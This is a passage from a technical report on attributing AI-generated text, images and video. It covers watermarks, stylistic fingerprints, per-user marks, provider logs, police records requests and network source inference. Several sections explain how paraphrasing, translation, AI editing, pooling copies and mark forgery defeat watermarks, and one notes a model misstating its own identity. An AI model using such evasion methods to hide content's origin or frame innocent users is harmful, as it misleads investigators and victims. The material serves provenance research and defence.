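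*Visual Attribution Limits and Graded Provenance Auditing in Commercial Video-Generation APIs* concludes that such evidence can justify a closer look but not an accusation, partly because of what it would take to verify the error rate. Suppose a reseller swaps 10% of its clips and a buyer tests 30. To catch the reseller 95% of the time, the buyer has to act on a single flagged clip. To keep the risk of a false accusation at 1% across 30 honest clips, the false positive rate *q* for each clip must satisfy

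1 − (1 − *q*)^30 ≤ 0.01,

so *q* can be at most about 0.0335%. Confirming a rate that low with 95% confidence takes ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *q*), or 8,943, genuine clips without one false alarm. At the prices TokenRhythm paid, that would cost between about $1,170 and $10,400 for each model.

The buyer would also need to know that the reference clips were genuine. Of the ten models in the main comparison, only three Seedance tiers had signed records confirming the tier. For the rest, TokenRhythm had to rely on the reseller's labels. The poor result for the two Wan tiers could mean that they look alike, that they share one model, or that the reseller had already substituted one for the other. An investigator can reduce this uncertainty by buying reference clips directly from the company that runs the model.

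## Tracing AI-written text

Suppose three websites that resemble local newspapers also run a 600-word article about the mayor's bribe, and dozens of accounts post short comments linking to it. An investigator can again ask which model wrote the words, but text holds much less evidence than a clip. A picture of 512 × 512 pixels has 786,432 colour values, and software can alter most of them slightly without anyone noticing. A 150-word post has only about 200 tokens (the words and word fragments a language model writes one at a time), and readers can see every change to them.

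Young and colleagues note that signed records work only for text in formats that support metadata, such as Office documents and PDFs. Pasting a paragraph from one of these files into a web page leaves the record behind.

Rewording is the bigger problem because another model can rewrite the article in seconds, keeping the accusation while replacing most of the words that held the evidence. Text is easier to trace in one respect, because platforms don't recompress it. A pasted copy keeps the exact wording, so a search for one unusual sentence can find other copies.

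### The green-list watermark

Providers can hide a watermark in the choice of words. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed a method that later researchers still use for comparison:

1. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, as it normally would.
2. The software computes a hash of the previous token and uses it as the seed for a random number generator.
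3. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list, which holds a share γ of the tokens, and a red list with the rest.
4. The software adds a fixed bonus to the score of every green token.
5. The model picks the next token at random according to the adjusted scores, and the process starts again with new lists.

After "Barack", the token "Obama" is so likely that the bonus makes no difference. Where many words would fit, the model picks green ones more often than it would by chance.

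A detector needs the hash function and the number generator, but not the model. It rebuilds the lists, counts the green tokens G among all T tokens and calculates

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

The top line is the number of green tokens beyond what unmarked text should contain, and the bottom line is the standard deviation of that number. Here is the calculation for two passages in which 40% of the tokens are green, with γ = 0.25:

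| | Long passage | Short passage |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 200 | 25 |
| Green tokens | 80 | 10 |
| Expected in unmarked text | 50 | 6.25 |
| Standard deviation | 6.12 | 2.17 |
| z | 4.9 | 1.7 |
| Chance of so many green tokens in unmarked text | 1 in 450,000 | 1 in 14 |

Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a threshold of z = 4, so the detector would flag the long passage and miss the short one, even though the watermark is equally strong in both.

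The chances in the table come from the exact binomial distribution. The z-test approximates it with a normal curve, which would give about 1 in 2 million and 1 in 24, making a match look more convincing than it is. *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) also found in experiments that the z-test's false positive rate was consistently higher than its theoretical rate. Repetition can also cause false positives. If the article uses the mayor's full name 15 times and the surname happens to be green after the first name, a naive detector counts the same coincidence 15 times. Kirchenbauer and colleagues avoid this by counting each repeated sequence once.

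In tests on 200-token passages from a small model, the detector found 98.4% of the marked ones. Most of the misses were predictable text, such as passages the model had memorised. Light editing doesn't remove the mark from a long text. A strict version of the method splits the vocabulary evenly into red and green lists and bans red tokens. Someone who knew the lists and changed 200 of 1,000 tokens could create at most 400 red ones, and the remaining 600 green tokens would still give a z-score of about 6.3.

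### SynthID-Text's tournament

Google has marked Gemini's text with SynthID-Text since 2024. This watermark changes how the software makes the random choice between suitable words. *MirrorMark* (2026) sets out the method, called tournament sampling. With three rounds, it works like this:

1. The model calculates the probability of each possible next token.
2. The software draws eight candidates according to those probabilities, so a likely word can appear several times.
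3. A secret key and the few preceding tokens determine a pseudorandom score between 0 and 1 for every word in each round.
4. The software pairs the candidates, and the one with the higher first-round score advances from each pair.
5. The four survivors compete on their second-round scores and the last two on their third-round scores. The winner becomes the next token.

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". The eight candidates for the next word might be "grey" five times and "overcast" three times. The scores depend on the key and the preceding words, so "grey" may score higher here and "overcast" in another sentence. Averaged over all possible scores, each of the eight candidates is equally likely to be chosen, so each word appears as often as it would without the watermark.

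The detector recalculates the scores of the words in a passage and averages them. In unmarked text, the average is about 0.5. When a round compares two different words, the higher of their two random scores averages two thirds. Predictable text carries little of the watermark because both candidates are often the same word, and the average for those rounds stays at 0.5.

Google tested its SynthID-Text watermark on nearly 20 million live Gemini responses and found no significant difference in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings between responses with and without it. The test did not measure how often the detector could find the watermark. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) adds that Google used the setting that leaves each response's word probabilities unchanged, so equal ratings were expected.

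### How much text a detector needs

Nemecek and colleagues measured watermark detection on two open-weight models using the public version of SynthID-Text. OpenAI published results for its own watermark, textGrain, in October 2026. Rijo (2026) reports the results for psychology text in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*. Both tests aimed for a 1% false positive rate.

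| Watermark | Found at 200 tokens | Found at 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text, public version | 39% | 56–59% |
| textGrain, psychology text | about 80% | about 95% |

The models and subjects differed, so the table does not show which watermark is better. Nemecek and colleagues also used a simple average of the scores, while Google's public version includes a trained detector that may find more watermarked text. *TextSeal* (2026) avoids the trained detector because its results depend on its training texts, and a false positive could amount to a wrongful accusation. SynthID-Text has no formula for its false positive rate, according to *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (2026), so an examiner has to set the threshold by testing unmarked text. That text should resemble the suspicious article in subject and style.

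Nemecek and colleagues' detector did little better than guessing on computer code, with an AUROC of 0.55 on one model and 0.57 on the other, partly because most of the programs were short. Between 25% and 31% of the programs were identical with and without the watermark.

Editing weakens even a strong mark. OpenAI's detection rate fell to 17% after a quarter of the words were changed. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, prove that in very long texts the basic form of textGrain withstands less editing than an older watermark called Gumbel-max. Suppose a text has *n* tokens, edits leave a share *n*^−*p* of them marked, and the model's uncertainty about each token is around *n*^−*q*. Then textGrain is detectable only if *p* + *q* < 1/2, while Gumbel-max needs only 2*p* + *q* < 1. With *n* at 10,000 and *q* at 0.3, about 16% of the tokens must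 stay marked for textGrain and about 4% for Gumbel-max. These percentages are only a rough guide for any one article, because the theorem describes how the limits change with length.

Paraphrasing by another model greatly weakens text watermarks, and Nemecek and colleagues conclude from earlier research that translation removes them. This is a serious gap in tracing covert influence campaigns, which often publish the same story in several languages.

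United Nations University reports that the EU's code of practice excludes text of fewer than 200 tokens, so many social media posts don't need a mark. The article about the mayor, at roughly 800 tokens, is long enough for a useful test, but the comments linking to it are too short.

### What a match identifies

A text watermark identifies a provider, but each provider has its own key, so an investigator has to ask each one separately. As of early December 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 marked models, and the company offers its detector privately to groups such as regulators, police, media and fact-checkers. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations. OpenAI gives its detector only to approved researchers and expert organisations, and the watermark is optional for customers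 who connect their own software to its models through the API, so a propagandist using the API can leave it off.

A match does not prove that the model composed the article. Anthropic warns that its mark can appear on text that a person wrote and Claude translated or summarised. If one of the three websites used Claude to translate a human reporter's story, every word of the translation could carry the mark. Proofread text carries less of the mark because Claude chooses only the corrections.

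A match is also not supposed to reveal which customer generated the text. Anthropic says its watermark contains nothing that identifies a user, organisation or chat. Nemecek and colleagues point out that a company could give each customer a different key and identify the account by checking which key fits, without adding anything to the text. They found no outside test that could distinguish this from a single shared key. An investigator therefore has to take the provider's word for which it uses, or obtain its records with a legal order.

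Testing for a watermark without the key is also unreliable. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) repeatedly asked Claude Fable 5.1 to copy a sentence and then choose one of four words, looking for preferences that changed with the preceding text. Ten versions of the test found no such preferences, although Anthropic says the model is marked. One possible reason is that SynthID-Text leaves a word unmarked if the tokens before it have already occurred. If the software counts the prompt as earlier text, copying a sentence from the prompt would turn off the watermark for the word being tested.

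A redesigned test found a large shift in Fable's preferences, 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.07 and 0.12 for two Claude models that were unmarked at the time. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and the refusals were concentrated in certain contexts, so the result was inconclusive under Desyatirikov's rules. An unmarked model from another company later showed a shift of 0.59 in the same kind of test.

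### Recognising a model by its style

Without a watermark, an investigator can compare the article's style with samples from known models. Language models differ in word choice, sentence openings and formatting, and a classifier can learn these differences from examples. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to identify whether a text came from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini or DeepSeek. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

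Much of the signal survived when another model paraphrased or translated the responses, but summaries were much harder to attribute. Sun, Yin and colleagues trained their classifier on text rewritten in the same way, an advantage investigators rarely have. As with recompressed clips, an investigator who suspects rewriting should rewrite the reference samples in a similar way, and give the result less weight if that isn't possible.

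Models that a classifier was not trained to recognize cause the same problem for text as for images. Bitton, Bitton and Nisan (2025), in *Detecting Stylistic Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, combined three classifiers and accepted an answer only when all three agreed. On text from four known model families, 99.88% of the accepted answers were correct. But the system attributed 74.2% of the texts from DeepSeek-R1, which was not among the four, to OpenAI. DeepSeek's model may have learned from OpenAI's output or from similar material, but the classifiers' results do not show which. In a real investigation, this error would have sent the reporter to the wrong company.

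Asking a chatbot to explain an attribution adds little, because the explanation can be consistent but wrong, or too vague to check easily. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Could AI Trace and Explain the Origins of AI-Generated Images and Text?* that GPT-4o gave highly consistent but less specific explanations for content from OpenAI's own models.

### The dispute over limits

Researchers disagree about whether detection can keep working as models write more like people. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved a limit for any detector. If D is the total variation distance between human and model text, the measure of difference that also limits model attribution, then

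AUROC ≤ ½ + D − D²/2.

The proof starts from the fact that a detector's true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most D. Averaging the highest possible true positive rate over all false positive rates gives the formula. If D is 0.2, the best possible AUROC is 0.68, and as D approaches 0, this maximum approaches 0.5, the same as guessing.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that this limit applies to a single sample. If a detector can examine several independent samples from the same source, small differences add up, and detection becomes possible again unless D is exactly 0. A standard inequality shows how many samples are enough. For *n* independent texts, the distance between the two possible sources is at least

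1 − 2e^(−*n*D²/2).

With D at 0.2 and 150 texts, this is about 0.90, so the best rule would be right at least 95% of the time. Fewer texts may be enough in practice. But the number needed for this guarantee rises steeply as D shrinks, reaching 15,000 when D is 0.02.

Both results are correct, and which one matters in practice depends on how many independent samples an investigator has. A teacher with one essay, or a reporter with one comment about the mayor, has only the single sample that Sadasivan and colleagues considered. Chakraborty and colleagues also found that detectors improved on longer passages, but sentences from one article, like frames from one clip, provide less evidence than the same number of independent samples.

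A network of accounts or websites comes closer to the favourable case because it may publish thousands of texts written with one system. The investigator first has to show that the accounts belong together, using evidence such as shared servers or synchronised posting. Grouping accounts by their similar style and then citing that style as proof of a common model would be circular. Near-copies of one article count as little more than a single sample, and the calculation fails if people wrote some of the texts or the operators switch models.

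### Prompts and refusals left in the text

Careless publishing sometimes reveals AI use without any statistical analysis. In January 2024, Futurism found Amazon products whose names were refusals mentioning OpenAI's use policy. Sellers had apparently pasted a chatbot's replies into their listings without reading them.

Similar mistakes helped expose CopyCop, a network of fake news websites that the security company Recorded Future linked to Russia in *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024). The network used language models to rewrite real news organisations' articles with a political slant. Some articles still contained the instructions given to the model, including requests to rewrite a story from a conservative point of view. Others included the model's notes about the tone it had used.

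An instruction of this kind is strong evidence that a model processed the article, and it shows what the operator wanted. It does not identify the model, because the same request would work with almost any model. The exact wording may be more useful to a provider, which could search for it in any prompts it has stored. If the same odd instruction appears on several websites, that is a reason to look for a common operator, though one site may have copied the article from another.

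A refusal that names OpenAI is better evidence of the provider, but not conclusive. TechCrunch reported in December 2024 that DeepSeek's V3 model often identified itself as ChatGPT, and anyone can type a fake refusal into an article to implicate a company. A stated training cutoff date can narrow the list of models, but models get their own dates wrong. The investigator should look for several such slips over time and check whether they fit the style evidence.

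In *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), Recorded Future concluded that the CopyCop network was itself running uncensored models based on Meta's open-weight Llama 3, so no outside provider would have a log of its prompts.

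## Finding the account that generated the content

The reporter may be able to use a watermark or a model fingerprint to identify which company's generator made the mayor video, but normally only that company's staff can work out which customer requested it. If the company puts a different watermark in each customer's output, staff can identify the customer from the clip itself. If the company keeps copies or descriptions of everything its models generate, staff can search them for the clip and see whose request produced it.

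### A different watermark for each user

Jiang and colleagues set out the first method for a service that gives every user a string of 64 bits:

1. When someone registers, the provider chooses a string for them and stores it in a database.
2. Whenever that user generates something, the encoder writes their string into it as a watermark.
3. To check a suspicious file, the decoder reads 64 bits from it.
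4. Software compares those bits with every user's string. The share of positions that agree is the bitwise accuracy.
5. If the highest bitwise accuracy reaches a threshold τ, the provider treats the file as its own output and attributes it to the best-matching user. Otherwise it attributes the file to nobody.

If the string decoded from the mayor video agreed with the man's in 61 of 64 positions, the bitwise accuracy would be 95.3%, enough for a match at τ = 0.9.

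The choice of threshold matters because a large service compares each file with many users' strings. If a service has 100 million users with independent random strings, and each of the 64 bits decoded from an unmarked photograph is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability, the chance that the photograph matches a particular user is the binomial probability that enough bits agree to meet the threshold. The earlier formula for false matches then gives the chance that it matches at least one user.

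| τ | Bits that must agree | Chance of matching one given user | Chance of matching anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 58 of 64 | 4.5 in a trillion | 0.045% |
| 0.8 | 52 of 64 | 2.3 in 10 million | Almost 100% |

At the lower threshold, the average unmarked photograph would match about 23 innocent people. If a small bias in the decoder made each bit agree with a user's string 55% of the time instead of 50%, the limit at τ = 0.9 would rise from 0.045% to 6%. In experiments, Jiang and colleagues found fewer false matches than their formula allowed.

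A provider can use a lower threshold if other evidence has already narrowed the list of suspects. With 1,000 candidate accounts, the chance of a false match at τ = 0.8 is about 0.02%. The lower threshold could help with a badly compressed copy, provided the customer who generated the content is on the list.

### When the right user wins

Compression flips some of the bits, so the provider also needs to know how much damage the method can tolerate. Let *n* be the length of the strings and α the largest share of bits that any other user's string has in common with the man's. If the decoded bits agree with the man's string in *m* positions, they can agree with another user's in at most *n* − *m* + α*n*. The man is therefore certain to be the best match once *m* is more than (1 + α)*n*/2. If each bit survives independently with probability β, the chance of a correct attribution is at least

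P(*m* ≥ max{⌊(1 + α)*n*/2⌋ + 1, τ*n*}),

where *m* follows a binomial distribution with *n* trials and probability β.

With 64 bits, α = 0.8 and τ = 0.9, at least 58 bits must survive. The guarantee is above 99.99% if β is 99%, but only about 54% if β is 90%. Lowering τ would not raise the guarantee, because the similarity between users' strings also requires 58 bits.

For this reason, Jiang and colleagues choose strings that are as different as possible. Finding the best string for each new user is computationally intractable, so they use an approximate search that takes about 24 milliseconds. Among 100,000 users, any two of the strings it chose agreed on at most 73.4% of their bits, compared with 87.5% for random strings. With the random strings, the guarantee would require 61 surviving bits, and the guarantee at β = 90% would be only about 11%.

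In tests with 100,000 simulated users, three watermarks traced unprocessed images to the right account more than 94% of the time for every user, and at least 98% of the time for more than 99.9% of users. The false-match rate was close to zero on 1,000 unmarked images, but that is too few images to confirm a rate as low as 0.05%. The test images were also only 128 pixels wide.

JPEG compression had little effect on attribution until its quality setting fell below 40, when correct attributions dropped sharply. An attacker with access to the decoder could reduce correct attributions to zero without visibly damaging the image, but one who could only query the detector had to spoil it. In a separate test on text, paraphrasing reduced attribution to almost nothing unless the researchers had trained the watermark's decoder on paraphrased examples.

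Editing with another AI model is a harder test for a watermark, because the editor redraws parts of the picture that hold it. In *TRACEMARK*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 100 users different watermarks and measured how often each system still identified the right user after an edit. Random guessing would be right 1% of the time.

| Watermark | After InstructPix2Pix | After SDXL-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
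| TrustMark | 49.5% | 0.9% |
| RoSteALS | 97.5% | 24.9% |
| VINE-R | 52.9% | 92.2% |
| Robust-Wide | 91.7% | 64.8% |

The two editors changed the pictures by about the same amount, so the size of the edit doesn't explain the differences. Three of the four watermarks did best with an editor related to the model their developers used to build or train them, but a provider can't know which editor someone will use.

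Wu and colleagues also give a rough way to estimate when users become impossible to tell apart. If a share *p* of *k* bits flip at random, the information left over after distinguishing *N* users is

*k*(1 − H(*p*)) − log₂ *N*, where H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

A 64-bit string can no longer reliably identify one user among 100 million once about 14% of its bits have flipped. Longer strings tolerate more errors, but they are harder to hide and to read.

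TRACEMARK learns its marks by passing training pictures through the editor. It identified the right user among 500 in 87.5% of cases, but the test pictures came from the same pool as the training pictures. It needed a separate model for each editing instruction. It also had no "no match" option, so it would have matched an unmarked photograph to a user.

### Users who pool their outputs

A person with several accounts, or several people working together, can obscure the watermarks by combining copies. For example, if five accounts run the same photograph through an AI editing service that marks each copy differently, averaging the results leaves no clean bit string to read. Nurlanov, Weißberg and Bernard (2026) found in *Beyond Bit Matching* that TrustMark identified both accounts in only 35% of tests with two copies. With five copies, none of nine bit-string watermarks ever identified all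 five accounts. This is a strict measure, since even one name would usually be useful to police.

VectorMark assigns each user a random direction in a 1,024-dimensional space instead of a string. These directions are almost perpendicular to one another. If *K* users collude, the sum of their unit-length directions has length of about √*K*, so its cosine similarity with each colluder's direction is about 1/√*K*. For ten colluders that is about 0.32, while an innocent user's similarity stays near 0. At a threshold of 0.148, each innocent user has a one-in-a-million chance of being falsely matched.

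In tests with a million registered users and a stricter threshold to account for them, VectorMark flagged all ten colluders and nobody else 98.0% of the time. That rate fell to 52.1% with 15 colluders and 0.7% with 20. In about 1% of the tests with ten colluders, it flagged at least one innocent user. Redrawing the picture with a diffusion model erased the evidence completely but also changed the picture considerably.

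Pooling is less of a threat to an ordinary image generator, which usually makes a different picture for each request, so people don't have matching copies to average. Text is easier to combine, because people can paste together passages from several accounts. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach, 2024) adapts a type of code designed to trace leaked films. A distributor marks the scenes differently in each reviewer's copy, so that a film spliced together from several copies can still be traced to at least one of the people responsible.

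Cohen and colleagues prove that their scheme will identify at least one colluder and, except with negligible probability, no innocent user. The proof requires a cryptographically secure watermark, a limit on the number of colluders and enough surviving text. The amount of text required grows slightly faster than the square of that limit, so planning for four colluders instead of two takes more than four times as much. The scheme can detect AI text in short passages but needs longer ones to trace a user, so it would be little help in tracing the comments that link to the article about the mayor.

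### Forged marks and innocent users

A forged user-level watermark could get an innocent customer banned or arrested. Jiang and colleagues thought such forgery would be difficult without inside knowledge of the system. They tried one known attack on Stable Signature, PRC and a third watermark, and it failed on all 1,000 test images.

A stronger attack does work against PRC. *Reject and Report* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that a forger needs only one marked picture and a suitable image generator to transfer the picture's mark to other content. If PRC's hidden message contained an account number, an innocent user who posted an AI-generated landscape could unknowingly supply the mark for someone else's abusive image.

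Their defence, Tripwire-WM, keeps PRC's pattern of signs in the starting noise and adjusts the sizes of the noise values to store a short code describing what the picture shows. A forger who transfers the noise pattern also transfers the code, so the detector finds a valid mark attached to the wrong content. It then reports a forgery and can show the provider which picture the mark came from.

Wang and colleagues tested Tripwire-WM against forgers who had the provider's own image model. It accepted none of the marks they transferred to existing pictures and at most 1.8% of those in newly generated ones. The closest earlier defence accepted up to 55.0% and 46.2%, respectively. Tripwire-WM still accepted at least 99% of genuine marked images. However, the design assumes that forgers cannot query the detector or obtain the network that computes the content codes. A public detection tool would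 break the first assumption.

Zhou, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *MetaSeal*, take the opposite approach and let anyone with the public key check the mark. Their system computes a digital signature from the picture's content and hides it in the picture as a pattern like a QR code. A signature copied to a different scene should fail the check. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that making the mark survive more alterations also gives forgers more room to make changes that still pass.

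A dishonest verifier may forge a mark, since anyone with the tools and keys to read one may be able to copy it. An investigator should therefore check whether the provider's logs show that the account generated the content at the relevant time.

### Searching the provider's own records

Those logs can also identify the account without a watermark. Suppose the provider stored every video it generated, or codes computed from it, alongside the account, prompt and time. Staff could trace the mayor video like this:

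1. They compute the clip's cryptographic hash and look for an exact match. This finds only an untouched file, such as the one the man emailed to his friend.
2. If it fails, they compute perceptual hashes for frames of the TikTok copy and search for the closest stored codes.
3. They compare the best candidates with the clip by eye, because customers who enter similar prompts may get similar videos.
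4. They check that the provider generated the matching video before anyone posted it, then open the account's record.

The second step has the usual weaknesses of perceptual hashes, but storage need not be a serious obstacle. A 256-bit code for each second of a ten-second clip takes 320 bytes, so the codes for a billion clips would fit on one ordinary hard drive.

OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) describes one such system, a set of internal reverse-image and audio search tools that can trace videos back to its Sora generator "with high accuracy". It gives no error rates, and tracing a clip to Sora does not by itself identify the user who made it. Many Sora videos also had a visible, moving watermark with the creator's name, which the public could use to look for the account unless someone had cropped or covered it.

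A search can find only what the provider has kept. OpenAI closed the Sora app in April 2026 and scheduled API access to end in September. It told users it would permanently delete their data after any final export period. If a Sora clip surfaces after the deletion, OpenAI may have no stored copy to match it against and no record of the account that generated it.

Once investigators identify the tool that generated a piece of content, the tool's provider may be able to trace the content to an account. In January 2024, a recording in a cloned voice of President Biden urged people not to vote in New Hampshire's primary. Fortune (2024) reported that the security company Pindrop had identified ElevenLabs' technology in the recording. A person familiar with the matter said that ElevenLabs then traced the audio to its creator and suspended the account.

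### How police obtain the records

Providers can suspend an account on their own initiative, but they usually require a legal order before they give its details to the police. OpenAI's (2026) policy for American agencies requires at least a subpoena for information such as a name, and a search warrant or its equivalent for prompts and outputs. Each request must specify a time period and identify the account unambiguously. The company makes an exception for emergencies involving a danger of death or serious injury.

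OpenAI serves users in most of Europe through an Irish company, so police in other European countries generally have to go through Irish legal channels. This takes time, and records may disappear in the meantime. If American authorities ask, OpenAI will preserve data for 90 days while they seek an order, and this period can be extended by another 90 days. OpenAI normally tells the user before disclosing anything, unless the law forbids it.

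Requests have increased quickly, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* and the companies' earlier reports. These figures cover every kind of investigation, and most of the requests may be unrelated to tracing content.

| Company and period | Account details | Content | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
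| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 | 2 | 0 |

In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 146 of 224 requests for account details and 62 of 75 requests for content.

Police have already used a chatbot's output to look for an unknown user. *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) analyses the first known federal warrant for ChatGPT user data, which Forbes reported on in October 2025. American investigators wanted to identify the administrator of several child abuse websites, who had told an undercover agent about using ChatGPT and shared specific prompts and replies. Gizmodo noted that these appeared unrelated to the alleged crimes.

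The investigators quoted the exchanges in their application and asked OpenAI for the account behind them, including its owner's name, address, payment data and other conversations. OpenAI supplied a spreadsheet, whose contents are not public. Stanford CIS (2026), the internet centre at Stanford's law school, infers from the application's legal citations that the government regarded prompts and replies as stored electronic communications, which American law already has rules for obtaining.

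Police with a copy of the mayor video could likewise ask for the account that generated it. Pfefferkorn asks how well OpenAI can search for a prompt or reply when a warrant doesn't name an account, and how far back it can look. Two users are unlikely to get the same long, distinctive reply, and the same should be true of a ten-second video.

The mayor would have more difficulty in a civil case. OpenAI asks litigants for information that identifies the account, such as an email address, and warns that a name, phone number or network address alone may not be enough. Someone who has only the clip doesn't know the email address and may be suing partly to find out who made the clip. A user-level watermark would help if the court could order the provider to read it.

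### Where both routes stop

Neither route works when someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, because there is no account. Developers could mark each customer's copy of a model differently. *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) proposes such a scheme, in which combining several customers' copies produces a model that doesn't work. Such marks could help trace a leaked commercial model, but not one that everyone downloads from the same public page.

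If an account was stolen, tracing the content to it leads to the account's owner instead of the person who generated the content. In the Storm-2139 case, for example, a group used other customers' credentials to reach Microsoft's AI service. Login addresses and payment records may show that the owner was not involved. If employees share an account, as at an advertising agency, the provider may be unable to tell which of them made the request.

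Resellers add another step. When TokenRhythm bought clips through a gateway, the companies running the models may have known only the gateway as their customer. An investigator would then need a second legal order for the gateway's records, possibly in another country. If any company in the chain has deleted its logs, the investigator can't trace the content any further. Even with complete logs, the investigator may find only a disposable email address.

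### The privacy dispute

User-level marks affect every customer, although only a few customers cause harm. Someone who generates a cartoon of their president and posts it anonymously may not know that the picture contains their account number. A government with power over the provider could demand the account holder's name. Pfefferkorn raises the same concern about prompts that mention protests, abortion or immigration status, and argues that any company that stores readable user data will eventually receive requests for it.

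She also warns against "reverse" warrants, in which investigators start with a search term or a place and ask for information on everyone connected with it. Google received so many of these warrants for location data that it stopped storing Android users' location history. Pfefferkorn considers the ChatGPT warrant properly limited because it concerned one user and quoted distinctive exchanges, but she expects later applications to be broader.

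Jiang and colleagues reply that marks need not reveal anyone's identity to the public. The provider or another trusted body could keep sole control of the tools that read them, and disclose a name only for a good reason. This would protect users from strangers and stalkers. It does not answer Pfefferkorn's objection, because a government would send its demand to that trusted body. Customers also cannot easily check whether a company gives each of them a distinct mark, as Nemecek and colleagues found for text.

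A stronger argument for user-level marks is that they may require less stored data than searching outputs. To search its outputs, a provider must keep a copy or code of everything its customers generate. With marks, it needs only a table linking numbers to accounts, and it can look up a single file without opening anyone's history. People also demand access to large conversation archives for reasons unrelated to harmful content. In *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025), OpenAI objected to handing over 20 million ChatGPT conversations in the newspaper's lawsuit. VentureBeat reported that an earlier court order in the case made the company retain even deleted chats.

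A provider could reduce the risk further by giving each output a random number and deleting the record that links the number to an account after a fixed period, unless someone has reported the content. If that period were six months, a victim who discovered a fake in the seventh month could no longer find out which account made it.

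## Inferring the first poster from the pattern of spread

If no provider has a record of the mayor video, the reporter can still try to find out who brought it to a given platform. On Facebook or X, this may only require sorting the posts by time. The task is harder when the times are missing. Suppose people also forwarded the video on a messaging app. The reporter learns from interviews who forwarded it and who is in contact with whom, but most of these people have deleted their chats and can't remember when the video arrived.

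Network source inference uses this kind of information to estimate where a spread began. The investigator starts with a network of accounts and the set of accounts that shared the item, and ends with one account, a ranked list or a probability for each account. *Source Detection in Complex Networks* (Zhan, Ke and colleagues, 2026) points out that the source may be neither the first reported case nor the most influential participant. In the mayor case, the source is the person who brought the video to the app, not its maker.

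### The spreading model

Any estimate depends on a model of how content moves between accounts. Most of the theory uses the susceptible-infected model, which comes from the study of epidemics. An "infected" account has the item and can pass it on, while a "susceptible" one does not have it yet. Shah and Zaman (2010), in *Rumors in a Network*, founded this line of research with the following assumptions:

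1. The item starts at a single account. Before looking at the network, the investigator considers every account that has the item equally likely to be the source.
2. The item travels only along the network's connections.
3. An account that has the item keeps it and eventually passes it to all its contacts.
4. The delay on each connection is random and independent of the others, and all delays follow the same exponential distribution.
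5. The network is so large that the spread never reaches its edge.

Because the exponential distribution is memoryless, a friend who hasn't forwarded the video after an hour is as likely to do so in the next minute as they were in the first. In a network without loops, every account that could receive the video next is therefore equally likely to do so.

Real platforms violate all of these assumptions. TikTok recommends videos to strangers, several people may upload the same clip from another site, and most people who see a video never share it. The investigator also needs to know how users are connected, which people outside the platform seldom do.

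### Counting the possible orders

The mathematics is simplest on a tree, a network in which only one path connects any two accounts. Suppose also that the tree is regular, meaning that every account has the same number of contacts, *d*. After *k* accounts have shared the video, the number that could receive it next is

*dk* − 2(*k* − 1),

because the *k* sharers have *dk* connections between them, and each of the *k* − 1 links from one sharer to another uses up two. The probability of any particular order of sharing is the product of 1 / (*dk* − 2(*k* − 1)) for every *k* from 1 to *n* − 1, where *n* is the final number of sharers. This product is the same for every source and every possible order. The most likely source is therefore the account from which the largest number of orders could have begun. Shah and Zaman call this number the account's rumor centrality, *R*(*v*).

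To calculate it, picture the tree hanging from the supposed source *v*, so that each of the other accounts received the video from the one directly above it. Let *T*(*u*) be the size of *u*'s subtree, which consists of *u* and everyone below it. There are *n*! ways to list the *n* accounts, but an order is possible only if every account comes before all those below it. In a random list, *u* comes first in its own subtree with probability 1 / *T*(*u*), and on a tree these events are independent of one another. The number of possible orders is therefore

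*R*(*v*) = *n*! / (the product of *T*(*u*) over all *n* accounts).

Take five people, A to E, who form a line in which each knows only their neighbours:

| Supposed source | Subtree sizes, A to E | Product | *R* = 120 / product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 120 | 1 |
| B | 1, 5, 3, 2, 1 | 30 | 4 |
| C | 1, 2, 5, 2, 1 | 20 | 6 |
| D | 1, 2, 3, 5, 1 | 30 | 4 |
| E | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 120 | 1 |

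If A was the source, the video could only have moved along the line in one order. If B was the source, there are four possible orders, because A could have been the second, third, fourth or fifth to receive it. Counting all five possible sources, there are 16 orders, and six of them start with C. If all 16 are equally likely, C is the best guess, with a 37.5% chance of being right, compared with 20% for picking one of the five at random.

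Moving the supposed source from one account to its neighbour changes only two subtree sizes, so software doesn't have to repeat the whole calculation for each account, and the time required grows only in proportion to the number of accounts. The same relation implies that the account with the highest rumor centrality is the one with no branch containing more than half of the sharers. On a tree, it is also the account with the smallest total distance to all the others.

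### How often the best guess is right

Under that rule, the guess is wrong when one of the source's own branches grows to more than half of the total, so the chance of a correct guess depends on how evenly the branches grow.

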